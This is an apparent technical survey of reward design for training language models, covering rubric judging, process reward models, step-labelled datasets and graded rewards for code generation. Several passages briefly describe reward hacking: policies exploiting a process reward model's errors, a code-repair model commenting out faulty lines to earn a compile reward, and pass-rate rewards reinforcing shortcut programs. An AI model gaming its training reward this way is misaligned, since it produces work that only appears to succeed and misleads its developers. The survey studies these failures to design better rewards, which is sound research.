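A reward model's single score can also hide which attributes the model has learned. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) froze reward models and trained small classifiers to read six attributes from their internal representations. No model ranked high on all six. Classifiers could tell harmful replies from harmless ones 90.9% of the time using the best model's representations, but 54.5% of the time using those of UltraRM, which was trained on UltraFeedback and other datasets. RM-Gemma-2B scored equally low, so UltraFeedback isn't necessarily the cause. A developer could use the same method in the audit described earlier, but a successful classifier shows only that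 the information is present, and the reward may not depend on it.

### How one verdict hides a difference

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give a statistical reason for judging criteria separately. Let Δ be how much better output A is than output B on one criterion, such as safety. A judge who considers only that criterion prefers A with probability

p_separate = σ(βΔ)

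where β is how sharply the judge responds to differences. A judge who gives one overall verdict prefers A with probability

p_overall = σ(β(αΔ + Z))

where α is the weight of safety in the verdict and Z is the weighted sum of the differences on everything else.

Suppose A is safer by 2 points but worse by 1 point on each of three other criteria, all four have equal weight, and β is 1. A judge who considers only safety picks A 88% of the time. For a judge who considers all four criteria, safety contributes +0.5 and the other three together contribute −0.75, so this judge picks A only 44% of the time, and nobody could tell from the overall verdict that A was much safer.

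Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, which is how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. Twice the information means that half as many comparisons give the same precision. For the size of Δ, the ratio is

overall / separate = α² × [p_overall(1 − p_overall)] / [p_separate(1 − p_separate)]

When both judges are close to evenly split, the fraction is about 1 and the ratio is α². With four equal criteria, α² is 1/16, so it takes 16 overall verdicts to learn as much about safety as from one separate verdict. If the developer wants to know about all four criteria, the separate judge must answer four questions per pair, so the advantage shrinks to fourfold.

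The calculation favours the overall verdict by treating Z as known. In practice, a learner sees only the winner and can't tell whether safety or style decided it. But the calculation also puts the overall verdict at a disadvantage by assuming that a judge is as uncertain about the average of four criteria as about any one of them. If the errors on the four criteria were independent, they would partly cancel in the average, the ratio would be nearer 1/4 than 1/16, and the fourfold saving would disappear.

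The argument also reverses when the difference is obvious. If Δ is 6 and the other criteria are tied, a judge who compares only safety picks A 99.8% of the time. The overall judge picks A 82% of the time, and by the formula each of its verdicts carries almost four times as much information about the size of the gap. Separate comparisons are therefore best at detecting differences that other qualities would mask, but they are poor at showing that a lethal dose is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, for the same reason that votes couldn't distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous advice.

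Motwani and colleagues' experiments give the idea some support. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 13 criteria, adding them one at a time. When the judge scored answers instead of comparing them, this improved the model's score on HealthBench, a test of health advice, by 13.4%, against 8.3% when the judge used a full list of criteria from the start. On short stories, however, the win rate over the untrained model was slightly lower when criteria were added gradually, at 55.7% against 57.5% with the full list. When the judge compared stories in pairs, adding criteria gradually raised the win rate on that benchmark from 69.6% to 73.9% but lowered the score on another from 82.0 to 80.9.

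The health criteria were easier to check, for example whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, and separate marks seem to help more when each criterion has a clear answer. But the method also changes what the policy is trained on over time, so the gains can't be credited to the extra information alone. It also needs many judgments. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, so applying all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for one prompt.

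### Ratings that repeat each other

Extra ratings add little information if they are strongly correlated. Some correlation is genuine, because correct answers are more helpful on average. The rest may be a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every rating. A polished reply might then get 4 out of 4 for correctness despite stating a wrong dose. If every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.8, five ratings reduce random error only as much as 1.2 independent ones would.

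In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings and overall preferences were closely related but not interchangeable. The difference between two replies' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference, but when the two ratings were the same, labellers still consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of cases.

Correlations between ratings can't show how much of their overlap is a halo effect, but a developer can test for it by planting errors. For example, the developer could change one number in a good answer so that it gives a dangerous dose. If the correctness rating falls and the coherence rating doesn't, the raters are separating the two. If both fall, or neither does, the extra columns in the dataset add little useful information.

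Highlighting errors limits the halo effect because annotators have to mark specific text, but it requires a rule for text that is wrong in two ways. Wu and colleagues told annotators to give each stretch of text one label and to check relevance first. A digression that contains a false and dangerous claim is therefore labelled irrelevant, with a weight of 0.3, and the falsehood goes unrecorded. In their data, 76% of the highlighted errors were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and some of these may also have been false. A developer worried about serious failures should have annotators check for the most serious kind first, or allow several labels.

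### Errors that nobody listed

A fixed list of attributes can't include a failure that its designers didn't foresee. Labellers can still penalise that failure through an overall preference, which is a reason to collect overall preferences alongside the attributes.

Another option is to let people describe what they notice and build the list afterwards. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from written comments on about 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model turned the comments into principles with a yes or no answer, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. This produced 1,414 distinct principles. A reward model trained on them beat Bradley–Terry models trained on matching data, and users can choose which principle it should apply to a given reply.

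Each of these labels is binary. The researchers argue that people already disagree about whether a whole reply deserves a 3 or a 4, and would disagree even more about degrees of conciseness. They dropped the 13.8% of principles that a reply had "partially" satisfied, because one person might use "partially" to mean 10% and another to mean 90%. So the gain came from stating what each judgment was about, without a finer scale. Written reasons don't always help. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a model trained to write out the labellers' reasons before naming a winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to name only the winner scored 90.0.

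The cleaning process can discard reports of rare failures. To remove eccentric opinions, *RLBFF* kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same reply had mentioned something similar, which cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000. If three people review a medical answer and only one notices that the dose is lethal, this rule deletes the warning. Agreement is a sensible test for matters of taste such as clarity, but an expert should check a single report of danger before anyone discards it.

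## Labelling which step went wrong

Outcome supervision labels only the final result of an attempt, while process supervision labels each step. Step labels do for a chain of reasoning what highlighted sentences do for a prose answer. Suppose a model has to solve 3(x + 4) − 2x = 5x − 8 and writes this:

| Step | Working | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x + 12 − 2x = 5x − 8 | Good |
| 2 | x + 12 = 5x − 8 | Good |
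| 3 | 12 = 4x − 8 | Good |
| 4 | 4 = 4x | Wrong |
| 5 | x = 1 | ? |

The right answer is 5. In step 4 the model should have added 8 to 12, but it subtracted. An outcome label marks the whole solution wrong, so training makes the three good steps less likely along with the bad one. Step labels mark only step 4 wrong.

Step 5 has no obvious label because it follows correctly from step 4 but its result is false. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this ambiguity as the reason for asking only where the first error is.

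### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Outcome labels can also reward bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) gives the example of a man who changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, which is three times a day. Asked how many masks he uses in two days, a model correctly answered 12 but wrote in its explanation that "there are 2 days in a day". A pass/fail reward for the correct answer also makes that false statement more likely.

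Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. One learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

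The two versions look almost equally good if you check only their answers. The reasoning figures are imprecise, though, because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

Hidden errors are more common on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition problems in the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the trend makes outcome labels least reliable on the problems where developers most want models to improve.

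### Reward models trained on steps

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. Uesato and colleagues trained one on human step labels and compared it with an outcome reward model, using each to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The step labels made little difference. The final-answer error rate was 14.1% with them and 14.8% without, and the reasoning error rate was 3.5% with them and 4.4% without.

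The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps, although it was trained only on outcome labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. When they trained a policy on this model's scores instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any step labels.

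They warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. It may not hold even for hard mathematics, given Zheng and colleagues' figures.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a much larger benefit. They trained reward models from GPT-4 and had each model pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. The process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time.

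Those two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. Their large process reward model stood in for human labellers and labelled one set of solutions for smaller reward models. The small models learned from one of three labels:

- a label for each step, up to the first error
- one label per solution, "good" only if every step was good
- one label per solution, based on the final answer

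Step labels worked best at every amount of data, followed by labels that mark whether a solution contains any error, then final-answer labels. Final-answer labels did worse than any-error labels because they mark a solution as correct when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Step labels and any-error labels both reveal whether a solution contains an error, so step labels did better only because they also show where it is.

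Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little benefit from step labels. In their experiments, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels pulled ahead as their number grew. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, compared with 75,000 for Lightman and colleagues.

However, Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues also trained policies with theirs. The policy trained on step labels gave wrong answers 12.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained on outcome labels.

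### Good, neutral and wrong

Lightman and colleagues published their labels as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 marked steps. A step is "positive" if it is correct, reasonable and makes progress. It is "neutral" if it is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, such as one that only swaps the two sides of an equation. Every other step is "negative".

The neutral mark roughly corresponds to inefficiency. Inefficiency was a problem early in the project, when labellers built solutions one step at a time and some solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps.

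The reward model learned to predict all three marks. Lightman and colleagues merged the neutral mark with one of the others only afterwards, when they turned the step scores into one score for the whole solution:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p_t is the probability that step t is good. If the five steps of the equation above had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.30, the solution would score 0.014. The reward model chose among 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% of the time when they counted as bad, a difference of four problems.

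Merging did no harm here because the test checked only the final answer, which a useless step doesn't change. A developer who pays for every word the model writes might want to keep the neutral mark to identify useless steps.

In most of PRM800K, labelling stops at the first negative step. This keeps the work manageable because finding the first mistake takes about as much effort as deciding whether the whole solution is correct. But it can miss the most serious failure. If a medical answer gets the patient's age slightly wrong in step 2 and recommends a lethal dose in step 6, the label records only the wrong age. A developer worried about dangerous steps should have labellers check every step for them separately.

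### Which errors reward models miss

Two benchmarks test how well models find faulty steps. ProcessBench, from Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 solutions. For each one, a model must find the first error or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero. The annotators did not classify the errors by type, because Zheng and colleagues considered that impractical.

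Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, avoided that difficulty by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to add a chosen kind of error. The score combines how well a model recognises good steps and bad ones. These are the average scores of 14 open process reward models, with human scores for comparison.

| Error | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 80.2 |
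| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| False statement | 61.5 | 84.8 |
| False statement made confidently | 64.2 | 86.1 |

If good and bad steps count equally, a model that approved every step would score about 46 on redundancy, so these reward models barely detected redundant steps. Their training may be part of the reason, since a reward model trained to count neutral steps as good learns to accept steps that add nothing.

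### Does naming the error help to find it?

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model called PathFinder-PRM. For each step, the model first predicts whether there is a mathematical error, such as bad arithmetic, and whether there is a consistency error, such as contradicting an earlier step. In a second pass, it uses both predictions to score the step. For step 4 of the equation, it should predict a mathematical error and give a low score.

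PRM800K doesn't label error types, so Pala and colleagues used a language model to add those labels. They discarded the model's labels when it detected no error in a step that a human had marked negative.

They also trained two simpler versions. One predicts only whether the step contains an error of either kind before scoring it, and the other scores the step directly. "Guided search" in the table is the average share of problems that a separate model solved on six mathematics tests when the reward model chose each step from eight candidates.

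| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named errors, then score | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One general error, then score | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

On PRMBench, almost all of the gain comes from detecting errors before scoring, and naming them adds only 0.4 points. On ProcessBench, detecting errors without naming them didn't help, but naming them added 2.5 points. Naming errors improved the score on all four of ProcessBench's problem sets, which is the paper's best evidence that naming an error helps to locate it.

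The gain in guided search is less convincing. Nearly all of it comes from two short competitions, AIME and AMC, where the version with named errors solved six more problems in total. On the other four tests the differences were small, and each version did better on some of them.

The benefit of a separate detection stage also depended on the training data. When Pala and colleagues trained only on PRM800K, the full version beat the score-only version by just 0.6 points on PRMBench and 0.3 on ProcessBench. Both gaps grew when they added about 55,000 automatically labelled solutions.

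The extra labels did not help with every kind of error. The score-only version was better at spotting redundant steps, scoring 57.9 against 52.1 for the full version. Pala and colleagues counted neutral steps as free of errors but gave them a bad final score, so the two error labels may have made the full version more likely to approve a step that was correct but useless.

They report that a PRMBench score of 67.7 beats the previous best of 65.5. That is true among the smaller reward models they compared, but Song and colleagues list a 72-billion-parameter reward model at 68.2.

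### Using error kinds to build the data

Developers can also use error names to decide which mistakes to put in the training data. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a correct chain of logic and insert one of eleven kinds of error, such as treating "or" as "and". A program then works out the later steps as if the faulty step were true. It also checks that the faulty step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so they know where the first error is.

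The reward model isn't given the names and learns only to score valid steps above invalid ones. When it chose among eight answers from Llama 3.1 on logic tests, average accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. It transferred poorly to mathematics, scoring 19.2 on ProcessBench.

Chi and Wang adjusted the mix of errors so that common kinds wouldn't dominate, but three of the eleven kinds still make up 54% of the data. They didn't train a model on the unadjusted mix, so nobody knows whether the balancing helped.

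They also asked general-purpose models to check 100 of these chains.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |

Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error takes more than ordinary step checking. But it would be harder even if it took only step checking, because a model has to judge every step correctly up to and including the first error. A model that judges each step correctly 86.6% of the time, independently of the other steps, would get five in a row right only 49% of the time. GPT-5 did somewhat better than that.

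### Where an error starts and where it shows

An error may not become visible until several steps after it occurs. Suppose step 2 of a medical answer contains a misread test result, the next steps follow sensibly from it, and step 6 recommends an obviously unsuitable drug. If a checker flags step 6 and a developer trains on that label, the policy learns to avoid a step that followed from its premises, and the misreading goes unpenalized.

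Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace such errors back to their source. They have a language model check whether each step follows from what came before and supports what comes next. If a step follows from what came before but doesn't support what comes next, the model examines that part of the reasoning in more detail. It then picks up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and checks whether the new version fits with the neighbouring steps.

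On 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench, the new method's advantage over one that checks each step only against earlier steps depended on the language model. Both methods found 68.1% of first errors with one Qwen model, but with a larger model the new method found 76.8% and the older method 71.0%. On sums of varying length, the older method was slightly better at the shortest length, but at the longest the new method scored 56.5 to the older method's 46.6. This fits the explanation, since an error in a longer chain can affect more steps before it becomes apparent.

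On medical reasoning, the smaller Qwen model found 40.0% of first errors with the new method, up from 27.6%, but it correctly passed 71.1% of the sound solutions, down from 81.8%. Labels from this method would identify the faulty step more often, but they would also mark more good reasoning as wrong.

### Learning step scores from few step labels

A reward model can score steps without learning from step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore uses "process reward model" to describe what a model scores and "process supervision" to describe the labels it learns from. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a fifth of PRM800K's labelled solutions with a larger number of outcome labels.

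Their model predicts two probabilities for each step. The break probability, α, is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound. The repair probability, β, is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was already faulty. If p is the probability that the reasoning is sound, each step updates it as follows:

p_new = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose p is 0.95 after step 3 of the equation. If step 4 has an α of 0.90 and a β of 0.05, p falls to about 0.10. If step 5 is ordinary algebra, with an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.02, p stays near 0.11. If the model instead writes "wait, 12 + 8 is 20" at step 5 and β is 0.80, p recovers to about 0.81. A reward model can't learn about such recoveries from labels that stop at the first error. It can learn about them from an outcome label, because the label sets a target for the last p and training passes the correction back through every earlier step.

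Gan and colleagues also trained the model on each kind of label alone.

| Labels | Choosing an answer | Guided search | ProcessBench | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Step only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

For choosing a finished answer, outcome labels alone are nearly as good as outcome and step labels together. Step labels matter much more for finding the error, where leaving them out lowers performance by 9.6 points.

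The last column gives a policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. Gan and colleagues used the step scores only when every attempt in a group had failed, which is when an outcome reward provides no signal. Ordinary GRPO, rewarded only for final answers, reached 63.0, so the combined labels added 2.4 points. The gain came entirely from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. The average over the other five tests fell slightly.

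Poor step scores can be worse than none. One policy scored 59.2 before training and 59.0 after training with a conventional process reward model, which had itself been trained on step labels alone.

The restriction to failed groups comes from *VeriGate* (2026), which warns that a policy trained directly on a process reward model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes instead of reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned judge to check each step against a declared rule about what kind of input and output the step may have. This requires no step labels, but the check misses any error its rule allows. For example, a rule that each step must produce a valid equation would accept 4 = 4x.

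## Rewarding failed programs by how far they got

Developers rarely need people to sort the failures of computer programs. A test harness, the software that runs a program's tests, already records whether the model produced any code, whether the code compiled, and whether it crashed, ran out of time or returned a wrong answer. A binary reward gives all of these failures a 0. In *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), about 60% of failed answers to competition-style problems gave wrong output, 25% printed nothing, 8% timed out, 5% crashed and 2% ran out of memory.

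### Three reward ladders

A developer can instead reward a program for each stage it reaches. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of this scheme. Sijwali and Saha added more stages, and *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme beyond correctness to speed.

| Outcome | Le and colleagues | Sijwali and Saha | Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code found | not listed | 0 | −0.05 |
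| Doesn't compile | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Wrong output | −0.3 | 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for tests passed | 0.10 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed |

Le and colleagues subtracted the reward of the model's most probable answer from each program's reward, so a program that crashed could count as an improvement if that answer didn't compile. Without this subtraction, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 2.20% to 1.36%. But they never trained a model with a binary reward for comparison, so their results don't show whether giving different failures different rewards helped. The trained model's programs compiled more often but also crashed more often.

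Sijwali and Saha's evidence is weaker still. Their best model wrote valid Python for 60% of test prompts, up from 45%, and was the only one to pass any test. With 20 prompts, that means valid Python for three more prompts and a passed test on one. They didn't compare the ladder with a binary reward either. Their reported average reward of 0.41 is also lower than their formula allows. The ladder supplies 60% of the reward, and a security check that every program passed supplies the other 40%. If 60% of programs score at least 0.2 on the ladder for valid syntax, the average reward should be at least 0.47.

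### What happened without the ladder

Jing and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks that involve writing a faster replacement for a working program, then tested it on 306 others. They did one training run for each version of the reward.

| Reward | Correct programs | Share of correct programs no faster than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.1% | 26.5% |
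| Full reward | 54.6% | 15.0% |
| No failure ladder | 39.5% | 21.5% |
| No bonus for beating the original | 40.5% | 21.0% |
| No bonus for matching an expert's program | 39.9% | 22.1% |
| Speed only | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Binary, correct or not | 50.0% | 36.6% |

Removing the ladder lowered the score by 15 points, but this isn't strong evidence that the ladder helps. Removing either of two small speed bonuses lowered it almost as much, although a failed program can never receive them. The binary reward, which also has no ladder, came within five points of the full reward. The most likely explanation is that single runs vary a lot, and Jing and colleagues caution that the comparison can't establish that any component is necessary.

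The model trained with the full reward solved 34 tasks that the binary-reward model missed, and missed 20 that the binary-reward model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, even if repeating a training run always produced the same model.

If the ladder worked as intended, it should at least have reduced the early failures. Yet 90 of the 306 programs failed to compile or run after training with the full reward, against 60 after training with the binary one. (Another table in the paper puts the first figure at 139, which would make the gap wider.)

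### Rewarding the share of tests passed

In Jing and colleagues' ladder, a program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same 0.10 as one that passes none. The obvious refinement is a pass-rate reward, equal to the share of tests passed. Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of this reward with a binary one.

They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. They used two training methods, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The runs in each pair differed only in their reward. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a test problem, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves it.

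| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first pair of runs, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the binary reward caught up. For 97% of the training problems, either both resulting models solved the problem at least once or neither did. The same was true for 94% of the 403 test problems. So partial credit did not achieve its main purpose, which was to help the model solve a new set of hard problems.

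Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and then switching to the binary reward. Training with the switch reached 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost exactly the same as with the binary reward alone.

It is less clear whether partial credit does harm. Binary rewards scored about two points higher on pass@16 in all four rows, but the paper gives no error bars. In the first row, the binary model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate model solved. Chance could easily produce that split.

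Some evidence does favor partial credit. In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 three times with each reward, and the pass-rate reward beat the binary reward by 0.4 to 0.5 points on pass@1 at every size. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached the binary reward's final score in about 21% fewer steps, which fits the early lead that Li and colleagues saw. A developer who can only do a short run may therefore gain something from partial credit, but neither set of results suggests that the final model will be much better.

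### Why passing more tests can mean little

Li and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each entry in turn. The numbers became so large that the program timed out after passing 84% of the tests, and fixing it would require a different algorithm. Another attempt used a better method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error that needs only a small repair.

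The next table shows a similar pair in a group of four. This time the shortcut returns wrong answers on hard cases instead of timing out. Under a binary reward, all four advantages would be 0.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Advantage from pass rate | Jing and colleagues' ladder | Advantage from ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 80% | +1.68 | 0.10 | +0.90 |
| Nearly correct | 20% | −0.15 | 0.10 | +0.90 |
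| Crashes | 0% | −0.76 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Doesn't compile | 0% | −0.76 | 0 | −1.51 |

Rewarding the pass rate makes the shortcut more likely and the nearly correct program less likely. The binary reward doesn't help the model learn from this group, but it also doesn't favor the shortcut over the nearly correct program.

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed and asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to compare each attempt with a correct solution. Of these, 318 had both a fixable attempt and one that took a wrong approach. In 36.5% of the 318, the best of the wrong approaches passed more tests than the best fixable attempt. In the rest, the best fixable attempt passed at least as many, so the pass rate is a noisy guide but doesn't usually rank the two backwards.

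Training also depends on which attempts score above the group's average. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, at least one attempt with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one fixable attempt had a negative one. This figure depends heavily on the judge, and fell to between 21.5% and 41.9% when Li and colleagues changed the judge's instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%.

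Li and colleagues ran a more direct test that doesn't need a judge. They made one small training update from each failed group and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. On average its probability barely changed, because some attempts pushed it up and others pushed it down. When they added a correct program to the group, reworded so that the model wasn't just copying, the known program became clearly more likely.

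### Does a ladder escape this objection?

Rewarding failed programs by how far they got makes sense in part, because every correct program compiles and runs. A model that learns to close its brackets has made a necessary fix, whereas a model that perfects a shortcut may have to abandon it. In the table, the ladder also avoids penalising the nearly correct program. But it still reinforces the shortcut, and it can rank a worse program above a better one. If the nearly correct program were missing a bracket, its reward would drop to 0, below that of a program that prints the same number every time.

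The strongest evidence for a graded reward comes from *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), in which a model writes code that sets up planning problems, such as delivery routes, for a mathematical solver. A correct result earned 1 and a wrong number earned 0. An impossible mathematical model or missing code earned −0.1, and basic coding errors earned −0.15. On 93 hard problems, the graded reward raised pass@1 to 34.4%, from 25.5% with a binary reward.

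Pass@8 rose from 47.3% to 49.5%, or only two more problems. The ladder seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The binary run may also have been unlucky, since it ended below the 26.9% that the original model scored before this training. In a related set of runs, identical starting models scored from 33.9% to 40.1% on a validation set because of small numerical differences. The nine-point gain is larger than that range, but without repeated runs it's hard to say how much of it the ladder caused.

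*SLAI T-Rex-V2* subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike Jing and colleagues' method, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The difference may matter, because dividing, as standard GRPO does, magnifies small gaps between failures. If seven programs don't compile and one runs but gives a wrong answer, Jing and colleagues' ladder gives the wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct program in a group would get under a binary reward. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, a wrong answer among seven coding errors gets +0.13, while a correct program among seven wrong answers gets +0.88. A developer who wants the lower rungs to count for less than correctness needs to check the normalization as well as the rewards.

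The same project also tested a way to keep the best failure in a group from getting a positive advantage. When every attempt failed, this method compared their rewards with a fixed value of 0.1 instead of the group mean, so every advantage was negative. Its best validation score was 47.2%, against 50.0% for the ordinary method, and by the end of training the answers were more than twice as long.

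Wang and colleagues' coding experiments show what happens to the failures. When they added rewards for valid syntax and successful execution to the pass-rate reward, average pass@1 rose from 48.4% to 49.7%. Their full method, which also rewards structural similarity to a reference solution, gave these outcomes.

| Outcome | Binary reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 7.3% | 4.8% |
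| Crash | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Timeout | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answer | 32.0% | 36.1% |
| Correct | 47.9% | 50.3% |

The first three kinds of failure fell by 6.5 points in total, but correct programs rose by only 2.4. An increase in wrong answers accounted for the rest. A reward based on execution stages is limited because it can't distinguish one wrong answer from another, and wrong answers were already about 60% of the failures under the binary reward.

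A model can also learn to aim for the partial reward instead of a correct program. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) warns that a model asked to repair code that won't compile can earn a reward for compiling by commenting out the faulty lines. It therefore gives at most 0.5 for compiling and the full 1 only for a repair that also matches the meaning of the known fix.

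Progress through the stages also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. *SyncPlan* (2026), which trains language models to coordinate long sequences of actions, gives its largest penalty, 1.0, to a deadlock, in which actions wait for each other forever. The penalty for a syntax error is at most 0.1, although a plan with a deadlock gets further than one with a syntax error. By contrast, a program that runs to the end, deletes a user's files and prints a wrong answer would reach the highest failing rung of Jing and colleagues' ladder.

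Failure kinds can also help decide which part of a program to blame. *RLTF* (2023) ties some errors to particular lines and others, such as timeouts, to the whole program. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) runs a failed program alongside a reference solution and looks for the first point where they diverge. For the nearly correct program above, this could penalize the mistake without penalizing the correct code around it. The method does this only for programs that run but fail tests, where an execution ladder gives no further information.

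### Correct but slow

Speed gives the clearest case for going beyond a binary label in code, because two programs that pass every test can differ greatly in running time. Jing and colleagues score a correct program by how much of the gap it closes between the original program and an expert's:

speed score = (original time − new time) / (original time − expert time)

The score can't go below 0 or above 1. Beating the original adds 0.16, and matching the expert adds another 0.10. If the original takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a new program that takes 4 seconds scores 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. One that takes 12 seconds scores 0.15, the minimum for a correct program.

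This had a larger effect than rewarding failed programs by how far they got, which had an uncertain effect. The model trained with the full reward wrote programs that ran faster than the original on 142 of the 306 tasks, compared with 97 for the model trained with the binary reward. On a separate benchmark, EffiBench-X, the trained model's programs ran only 3.9% faster on average than the starting model's, so much of the skill may be specific to the training tasks.

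Training can discourage a correct program if its reward is only slightly higher than a wrong program's. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0.91 (fast and correct), 0.15 (slow and correct), 0.10 (wrong) and 0 (does not compile). Their advantages are +1.71, −0.39, −0.52 and −0.80, so training discourages the slow correct program almost as strongly as the wrong one. Raising the minimum reward for correct programs to 0.5 would change the slow program's advantage to +0.34, but all correct programs that scored below 0.5 would then get the same reward.

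*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) first trains on the pass rate, then adds a reward for efficient algorithms that applies only when a program passes every test. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, likewise advises keeping goals such as efficiency subordinate to correctness. Rewarding speed alone risks putting speed ahead of correctness, and in Jing and colleagues' experiment it gave the fewest correct programs of any trained version.

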